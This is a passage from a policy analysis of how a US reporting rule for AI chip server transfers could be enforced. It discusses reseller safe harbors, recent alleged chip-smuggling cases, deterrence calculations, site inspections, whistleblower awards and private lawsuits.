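The careless reseller still has a reason to report when the same repair request arrives in June. If it tells BIS promptly, it gets a reduced fine. If it repairs the server without telling BIS, it is no longer merely careless, and BIS could base the penalty on the $36 million sale price. If it adds backdated notes to the empty file, it may have committed a crime.

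The reseller from the earlier comparison of fault, which visited the front company's office, would fall between these two. It took more care than most companies would, but it never looked at the data center, so it would not automatically qualify for the safe harbor. It could still argue that its checks were reasonable. A safe harbor should be one way to prove reasonable care, and failing to qualify should not count as proof of negligence.

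### Forged papers and box-ticking

A published list of steps would tell smugglers what to prepare. They could register a company two years ahead, rent a small data center and print any certificate the rule requires. A reseller that suspects the truth could collect the documents, complete each step and keep its profit. Even in a case that might once have been obvious, BIS would then face a complete file and have to prove that somebody knew the report was false. Under strict liability, it would only have to prove that the report was false.

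Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as low in effectiveness, enhanced customer checks as medium and on-site inspections as high. They think document checks would work only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication. This is a serious objection to a safe harbor based on documents, because a reseller could qualify with certificates from the buyer, the least effective of the three kinds of check.

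The model avoids much of this problem by requiring a check that neither the buyer nor the reseller controls. The auditor should have no financial ties to either, as with the testing laboratories under the China rule, and should be chosen from a list, either by BIS or at random. Otherwise, resellers would soon learn which auditors never found problems and hire them. Auditors should test that the servers work and examine their labels, because smugglers have allegedly staged inspections with dummy machines. No system for accrediting such auditors exists yet, so BIS would have to create one or approve individual firms in the meantime.

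A clean audit shouldn't protect a reseller forever. If a stranger pays the invoice a week later, the reseller has a new red flag and loses its protection unless it investigates. A smuggler can prepare for one inspection more easily than keep payments, repair requests and shipping records consistent for years.

Some well-prepared smugglers would still get through, and the resellers they deceived would not be fined. That is acceptable, since a fine would not have helped those resellers detect the fraud. A reseller that was secretly part of the scheme and passed every check is more troubling. It would be guilty of deliberate deception, but BIS would need emails, payments or a witness to prove it. The safe harbor therefore makes a few of the worst cases harder to prove, in return for independent checks on many more sales than BIS could inspect itself.

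### Who should have to prove what

The reseller should have to prove that it completed each step, since it has the records. If it refuses to produce them, it should simply lose the presumption.

Once the reseller has proved that it took the due-diligence steps, BIS should have to show that the reseller more likely than not knew of the lie, missed a red flag that a reasonable company would have caught, or relied on a sham audit. Proving that it had seen no red flags would be hard for a reseller, so requiring that proof would leave the safe harbor offering little certainty. The burden of proof in criminal cases would stay the same. A reseller that didn't use the safe harbor should never have to explain why.

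BIS could ask for the auditor's report with the transfer report, so that it could challenge a weak audit within, say, 60 days, while the servers were probably still in place. But BIS's silence should not count as approval, because the agency couldn't review every report in that time and smugglers would benefit most from automatic approval.

### Small resellers

The 100-item threshold in the draft rule already exempts the smallest sellers. At $300,000 per server, a reseller has to report only if it sells more than $30 million worth within three months. An audit would cost a tiny fraction of the $1.8 million profit on the 120-server sale.

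Sellers of used servers would find audits harder to afford. A reseller that sold 110 old servers at $20,000 each would make $110,000 at the same 5 percent margin. If it sold ten to each of 11 customers and each site audit cost $5,000, the audits would take half its profit. It might reasonably skip them and accept the risk of a fine, and BIS would lose the information the audits would have provided.

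The rule could let resellers use a cheaper check for small orders, such as a live video tour in which the auditor chooses where the camera goes. Avellar and Grunewald consider video tours less reliable than visits because companies can stage or fake them, but the tours would be much better than a signed certificate. The rule should count buyers that share an owner, an address or a source of payment as one buyer, to stop smugglers from splitting a large order into small ones.

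Location data from the chips could eventually replace many of these tours. Nvidia has developed software that can indicate which country some of its chips are in. According to Tang and Tran, early versions of this technology are accurate only to within a few hundred miles. That would be enough to tell Malaysia from most of China, but not to tell Malaysia from Singapore or to confirm a street address.

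Auditing data centers instead of individual sales would also save money. A data center could pay for one audit a year and give the certificate to every reseller that supplied it, so each reseller would only have to confirm that its own servers had arrived. BIS already has a program for approved data centers abroad, which must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. A sale to an approved data center could satisfy the site check automatically.

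Approved lists tend to favor large companies, though, since they have the staff to apply and a record for BIS to examine. BIS could borrow the temporary status in the foundry rule, which after April 2026 treats eligible designers as authorized for 180 days after they apply. A new data center could have the same grace period if it first passed an independent inspection. Without the inspection, a smuggler could apply, receive the servers and disappear before BIS reached a decision.

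## Proof, detection and deterrence in recent chip-smuggling cases

In most recent chip-smuggling cases, people allegedly lied more to the companies that supplied the servers than to the US government. Under a reporting rule, many of the same lies would appear in transfer reports to BIS, and ECRA's ban on false statements would then cover them. A buyer that resold the servers without telling BIS would also commit a violation fairly easy to prove. But smuggling already carries severe penalties, so the rule would deter smugglers mainly by making BIS more likely to catch them.

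### The cases and the alleged lies

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, an unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers at their direction in 2024 and 2025, and large quantities went on to China without a license. To get the orders approved inside Super Micro, the defendants and the buyer's executives allegedly stated falsely in documents that the buyer would use the servers itself.

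Prosecutors describe this as deliberate deception. They charged all three men with conspiring to violate ECRA, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) adds that Super Micro's compliance staff held some shipments, and that Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get them released. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases to show that the buyer had enough data center space.

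Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that the indictment also accused Sun of making false statements to a Commerce Department officer during an inspection. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a judge will sentence Sun in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, so the allegations against them remain unproven. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) puts Liaw's trial in March 2027. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme.

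The Taiwanese case also concerns false assurances to suppliers. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung charged eight people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips, and a ninth in a related case about money taken from a distributor. According to the prosecutors' account in the Taipei Times (2026), false end-user documents said the servers would stay at a rented facility in Taiwan. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports that the defendants allegedly knew the facility didn't have enough electricity to run them all. A manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office allegedly still told Nvidia that the required checks were complete. The buyer's managers allegedly made another false statement to Super Micro's Taiwan branch to obtain 64 of the servers.

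The eight face charges of forgery and breach of trust under Taiwanese law. Prosecutors say 74 servers reached Chinese buyers and customs officers stopped the other 56. The prosecutors want five-year sentences for four of the nine defendants, according to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026).

Prosecutors allege that Greg Lui, who owns the California reseller EarthMade Computer, and others used false documents in 2023 and 2024 to send more than $300 million worth of servers to China. The documents allegedly named buyers and destinations that US rules would have allowed, according to Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026). The US Department of Justice's *San Gabriel Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Smuggled to China* (2026) lists the charges as conspiracy to violate ECRA and the EAR, smuggling,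 and conspiracy to launder money. Federal agents arrested Lui on 1 October 2026, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations. To convict him on the export charge, prosecutors will have to prove that he acted willfully.

Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, is under US investigation, but no US charges have been announced. *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) confirmed on 16 November that Commerce had opened the investigation in 2024 and that the Justice Department had since taken over the criminal side. It did not identify any false statement. Singapore has been investigating Megaspeed and several other companies over suspected false declarations connected with server purchases, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

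In February 2026, Singapore's police concluded that they had too little evidence of any offense by Megaspeed's former chief executive. They also judged that she had knowingly given investigators inaccurate information about her role, so they warned her and barred her from returning. That judgment is not a conviction. Megaspeed says it takes its export obligations seriously and is cooperating with US authorities. Singapore's investigations continue, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

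In January 2026, BIS settled with Exyte over 13 transfers to a restricted Chinese chipmaker. Unlike the other four cases, this one did not depend on a lie, and BIS did not have to prove what Exyte knew. Exyte had disclosed the transfers itself. It paid $1.5 million, and this is the only one of the five cases that has ended in a penalty.

### What a reporting offense would have added

Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 in the alleged Super Micro scheme. If the draft section 743.7 had been in force, reports on those transfers would have been due by 31 May and 30 June. If the Southeast Asian buyer had filed nothing, BIS could have started a civil case in July 2025, more than eight months before the criminal charges. ECRA would also have covered anyone who caused the buyer not to file.

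But BIS would first have had to know that the servers had moved, and it could not have learned that from a report the buyer never filed. Super Micro's honest report of its transfer to the buyer would have been more useful, because it would have listed the servers' serial numbers and named the buyer. At $300,000 per server, $2.5 billion buys about 8,300 servers, which need about 83 megawatts of power at 10 kilowatts each. BIS could have asked the buyer where it was getting the electricity.

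The servers often went from the United States to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan before delivery to Southeast Asia. The electronic filing made when they left the US would not necessarily have shown how many servers each later buyer received, but a transfer report would.

The reporting offense would also have been easier to prove for civil penalties, because BIS would not need evidence of who planned the diversion. It would not help prosecutors much in seeking prison terms, because they would still have to prove willfulness, and the conspiracy charges already cover the conduct. A November 2025 complaint from Texas (US Department of Justice, 2025) cites ECRA's general ban and its conspiracy clause, but not the clause on false statements. This is only one complaint, but it is consistent with the larger cases, in which prosecutors treat the false documents as part of a conspiracy.

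In the Taiwanese case, the rule might not have required a report of the resales. The 74 servers that reached China are below the draft's threshold of more than 100 in three months. The buyer would have had to report only if enough of the 56 servers that customs stopped had also changed owner or address in the same period. The original sale of 130 servers would more likely have required a report, in which the seller would have had to tell BIS where the servers were going. If the seller's managers were part of the scheme, as prosecutors allege, that report would have been knowingly false. If they were innocent, it would still have given BIS the address of a building without enough power for the servers.

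Another false report might have added nothing to the case against Lui, since ECRA already bans lying on export documents. But the companies in Malaysia would have had their own duty to report when the servers moved on. Prosecutors say two shipping companies there paid EarthMade more than $176 million in ten months. One alleged order was for 27 servers at about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. At that price, the payments would cover about 625 servers, or nearly 190 every three months, well over the threshold. A missing report from Malaysia could have led BIS to ask questions in 2024, but only if BIS knew the servers had left.

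Transfer reports might have been most valuable in the Megaspeed investigation. BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean officers in June 2025 and interviewed its chief executive. With earlier reports, they could have brought a list of serial numbers and asked to see each server. Megaspeed has since hired a law firm to inventory all its chips. If the inventory showed that any servers had moved without a required report, BIS could penalize the company even if nobody could prove which manager was responsible. So far, neither government has announced any such moves.

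The rule would not have helped in the Exyte case, which involved other equipment and began with the company's own disclosure. It may also not have helped in a second case from March 2026, in which prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send Nvidia-powered servers to China through Thailand. In CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, Nvidia says that its customer checks stopped the would-be smugglers from getting chips from it. If so, there was no transfer to report, though Nvidia has an interest in making that claim.

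### How likely detection has to be

A smuggler who cares only about money will go ahead if the expected gain, G, exceeds the expected penalty, p × F, where F is the penalty and p is the chance that the government finds the violation and collects the penalty.

If buyers in China will pay 30 percent more than the normal $36 million price for the 120 servers, the smuggler gains an extra $10.8 million. The table shows the chance of detection needed to outweigh that gain.

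| Penalty for the 120-server sale | Minimum chance of detection |
| --- | --- |
| $374,474: ECRA's fixed sum for one violation | Cannot deter |
| $1.2 million: the fixed sum in Representative Self's bill | Cannot deter |
| $19.3 million: the same share of the sale as in Exyte's settlement | 56% |
| $21.6 million: a criminal fine of twice the gain | 50% |
| $72 million: twice the value of the sale | 15% |
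| $144 million: four times the value, under Self's bill | 7.5% |

The fixed sums cannot deter smugglers, even if BIS catches every one, because they are smaller than the gain from smuggling. This is the best argument for basing penalties on the sale price when a reseller lies about a sale or hides it. The argument doesn't apply when a reseller forgets to report, because an honest company gains no premium and saves only the cost of filing. If that cost is $2,000 in staff time, the expected value of a $374,474 penalty exceeds it once the chance of detection is above about 0.53%.

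The 30 percent premium is only an assumption. Taiwanese prosecutors say the head of the buying company received more than $21.2 million in illicit proceeds from the 74 servers that reached China, or about $286,000 each. If all of that was profit, the gain on 120 servers would be $34.4 million, and a $72 million penalty would need a 48 percent chance of detection to offset it. If the proceeds include what the servers cost, the gain was much smaller.

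Delay weakens the penalty further. A smuggler who values money 10 percent less for each year of delay would treat a $72 million fine in five years as costing about $42.5 million today, so the chance of detection needed to deter him rises from 15 to about 25 percent. But the formula leaves out prison and the loss of future business. A salesman facing 20 years in prison may refuse the deal even if the chance of arrest is much lower than 15 percent.

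Linking a smuggler's sales to one another also greatly raises the expected penalty. Suppose a smuggler makes ten such sales, each with an independent 5 percent chance of discovery. If BIS penalizes only the sales it finds, the expected penalty is $3.6 million per sale, far below the gain of $10.8 million. But BIS has about a 40 percent chance of discovering at least one of the ten. If that discovery exposes the rest, the total penalty is $720 million and the expected penalty is about $289 million, compared with a total gain of $108 million. A database of serial numbers and past owners would help BIS trace the other nine sales. This calculation assumes that the smuggler can pay, which is often not the case.

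### Shell companies and owners beyond reach

If a shell company makes the sale, passes the profit to its owners and keeps $500,000 in its account, BIS can collect at most $500,000 from it, even if ECRA allows a larger penalty. Even if BIS were certain to detect the sale, the owners would come out more than $10 million ahead. If the shell kept $20 million, BIS would need a 54 percent chance of detecting the sale and collecting the full $20 million for the expected penalty to equal the profit.

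Shell companies are cheap to set up, including in the United States, and can close soon after receiving a letter from BIS. In November 2025, prosecutors charged four men with sending Nvidia chips to China through a sham real estate business in Tampa, Florida, according to Bloomberg's *US Accuses Four of Smuggling Advanced Nvidia Chips to China* (2025).

Foreign companies with plenty of money can be just as hard to collect fines from, because courts in many countries refuse to enforce another government's penalties. Suppose BIS has a one-in-ten chance of collecting a $72 million fine from an owner abroad. Even if detection is certain, the expected fine is $7.2 million, which is less than the smuggler's gain of $10.8 million. Arrest can be equally uncertain. Chang was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges, and the head of the Taiwanese buyer was still at large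 when prosecutors in Taiwan filed their charges.

Congress could require resellers to post a bond, but a bond large enough to deter smuggling is unrealistic. To secure a $72 million penalty, a reseller would have to post twice the price of the servers for a sale that earns it $1.8 million. A bond of $374,474, about 1 percent of the price, would be affordable and would cover the fixed sum. It would ensure that the government could collect small fines for late or careless reports, but smugglers would treat it as a business expense.

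Seizing the servers works better against a shell company, because it does not depend on the company's other assets. If the smuggler has paid $36 million for the servers, it loses that money when they are seized on the way to China, so it will lose money on average once the chance of seizure exceeds about 23 percent, even if it never pays a fine. If the Chinese buyer pays in advance, the buyer bears the loss instead, unless it gets its money back. The US Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes the seizure of more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash in another case. At $300,000 each, the 56 servers stopped in Taiwan would be worth almost $17 million.

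Reports under the draft rule would come too late for most seizures, since they can arrive as much as two months after the sale. BIS could ask for notice before delivery when a new company buys a large number of servers. That would delay some legitimate sales by a few days, but it would let officers check the buyer before the servers leave.

BIS can also pursue people and companies that remain within reach. The managers who run a shell can go to prison or lose the right to trade under any company name. Lui's company was in California, and if prosecutors prove the money-laundering charge, they can seek forfeiture of the money involved. The easiest companies to reach are large suppliers with decades of future sales to protect. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after Commerce asked Nvidia for its records on sales to Megaspeed. A buyer that depends on new chips may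 fear a supplier's refusal more than a fine.

### Certainty and severity

Under the formula, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Research on ordinary crime suggests that detection matters more. In a 2013 review, the criminologist Daniel Nagin found much more consistent evidence that likely punishment deters crime than that long sentences do. He attributed the effect mainly to the likelihood of getting caught. People may not know the maximum sentence, and they tend to discount punishment that may come years later.

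Smuggling servers takes planning and expensive goods, so smugglers may weigh penalties more carefully than burglars do. Evidence on companies is more limited but similar. In a 2016 review of studies on corporate crime, Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues found little evidence that punitive sanctions deter on their own. They thought regular inspections combined with advice to the industry were more promising.

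The chip cases are at least consistent with this. ECRA already allowed 20-year sentences during the alleged Super Micro scheme, and prosecutors say the scheme became "more brazen over time". The Commerce and Justice Departments say monetary penalties across export cases have risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration. It is too early to know whether the higher penalties have reduced smuggling, and a few cases against established companies may account for a large share of the increase.

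Nobody knows how likely a smuggler is to get caught. The two departments count 17 defendants in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. At $37,500 each, 140,000 chips would be worth about $5.3 billion.

The Super Micro and Lui indictments together allege about $2.8 billion in sales over roughly three years, but nearly nine-tenths of that comes from a single case. Because one case can account for so much of the total, the government can eventually trace a high share of smuggled chips and still have a very low chance of catching any one small smuggler. Smaller sellers are also the most likely to use a shell company.

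### Matching reports and inspecting sites

The draft rule relies on the seller alone to report a sale. If the buyer also had to confirm which serial numbers it received and where, a computer could compare the two reports. BIS could investigate when only one party had filed, when the addresses differed or when two companies claimed the same server. Manufacturers could add repair requests and warranty claims, which sometimes show where a server really is.

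Tax data give a reason to expect this to work. In a large experiment with Danish taxpayers, published in 2011, Henrik Kleven and colleagues found almost no evasion on income that employers or banks had also reported to the government, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. People have little to gain from lying on a report when they know the government has the same information from someone else.

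But employers usually have little reason to help thousands of workers lie, whereas a smuggling buyer and seller want the same false report. In the Super Micro case, the buyer's executives allegedly helped prepare the false documents, so a match between the two sides' reports would not have shown that they were true. Matching would work best when only one party is dishonest or when an owner forgets to report. BIS could catch some colluding pairs by comparing their reports with evidence from outsiders, such as electricity suppliers.

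Detection also requires site visits, preferably by government inspectors, who have no sales targets to meet. According to Taiwanese prosecutors, Nvidia and Super Micro required their own staff to inspect a buyer's site for any order of more than eight servers, but an Nvidia manager allegedly vouched for a check on a building that could not hold the order.

BIS has few such inspectors. Grunewald and Fist noted in 2025 that a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia. The Congressional Budget Office expected ten additional employees under the Chip Security Act. They would help, but they would also have to write the rule and handle its paperwork.

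Transfer reports could help BIS choose which sites to visit. Suppose 1,000 sites hold controlled servers and BIS can visit 100 a year. If it chooses at random, a smuggler has a 10 percent chance of a visit, below the 15 percent needed for a $72 million penalty to deter. If matching reports let BIS rule out 600 sites, the chance of a visit at each remaining site rises to 25 percent. But if visits miss a well-prepared deception half the time, the chance of detection is 12.5 percent, still below the threshold. BIS would then need both better targeting and more inspectors, or inspectors who test the servers instead of counting boxes.

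### Whistleblower awards

Smuggling a large number of servers takes many people, any of whom could report it. The nine defendants in Taiwan worked at eight companies, including a customs broker and a data center. Other employees may have seen an odd invoice or a delivery that never arrived. They have little reason to speak up if they would lose their jobs for it.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, from Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner, would pay people who give BIS useful information about export violations. As introduced in 2025, it offered them 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected and protection from retaliation. The Senate passed the Act in May 2026. As of 6 December, it was unclear whether Congress would enact it, separately or as part of the defense bill.

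An award of that size on a $72 million penalty would be between $7.2 million and $21.6 million. That could be more than the smuggler can pay for silence, because the smuggler has only a $10.8 million premium to share among everyone who has to stay silent. It would also make conspirators distrust each other, since the first to talk could collect the award. The law would need to deny awards to the people who planned the scheme but allow them for a junior employee who followed orders and then came forward.

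A reporting rule would make tips more useful. A warehouse clerk may not know whether a sale needed a license or who will end up using the servers, but the clerk can know that 120 of them left in June. If the clerk tells BIS, it can check its database for a report of the transfer. Without the rule, BIS would have to investigate the whole sale to learn whether the tip described a violation.

Whistleblower awards are a percentage of the fine collected, so if a shell company pays nothing, the clerk who reported it has taken a risk for no reward. BIS should be able to pay awards from a fund that collects part of the fines in other cases. It should also pay for tips that lead to seized servers, since the servers may be worth more to the government than a penalty it can't collect.

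The Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program, the usual model, pays awards only when penalties exceed $1 million. A similar threshold would exclude a tip about a missing report, which carries a maximum penalty of $374,474. That would be sensible for honest mistakes, because large awards for paperwork errors could overwhelm BIS with complaints from former employees and competitors. But BIS should judge a tip by what it uncovers, so a tip about a missing report that leads to a $36 million smuggling case should qualify.

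### Private lawsuits

Congress could go further and let private people sue companies that file false reports or none. The False Claims Act already lets a private person sue on the government's behalf for fraud against government programs and keep a share of the money recovered, even if the Justice Department declines to take over the case. As it stands, the Act probably would not cover transfer reports, because a company that fails to file one has not taken the government's money or avoided paying a debt to it.

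The main argument for private lawsuits is that BIS has limited staff and its priorities change. A competitor that loses sales to a smuggler may understand the market better than BIS does and be willing to pay for its own lawyers and investigators. Lawsuits could also continue under an administration that had lost interest in enforcement. Policy changes can have a large effect on enforcement, as they have on the number of gun dealers' licenses revoked.

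Private lawyers would look for defendants who can pay, so they would rather sue a large American cloud company over a missing serial number than a smuggler's empty shell company in another country. Under strict liability, the lawyer would need to prove little beyond the error, and the company might settle to avoid the expense of a trial. Fear of such suits would also discourage companies from correcting their own reports, because each correction would give a plaintiff evidence.

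Lawsuits could harm investigations too. The Commerce Department investigated Megaspeed for about two years before it confirmed anything publicly, and an early lawsuit could have warned everyone involved. Plaintiffs would also seek documents showing where thousands of advanced chips are and who uses them, which owners and the government have good reasons to keep private. Filing the complaint under seal, as the False Claims Act requires, would reduce the risk of warning those involved but not the risk of disclosing this information.

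Whistleblower awards would provide most of the information that private lawsuits would, while leaving BIS to decide which violations to pursue. If Congress wants private lawsuits as well, it should limit them to knowingly false reports and deliberate failures to file, and let the Justice Department take over or dismiss any suit. A competitor with real evidence of smuggling could still sue, but no one could profit by suing over another company's typing errors.
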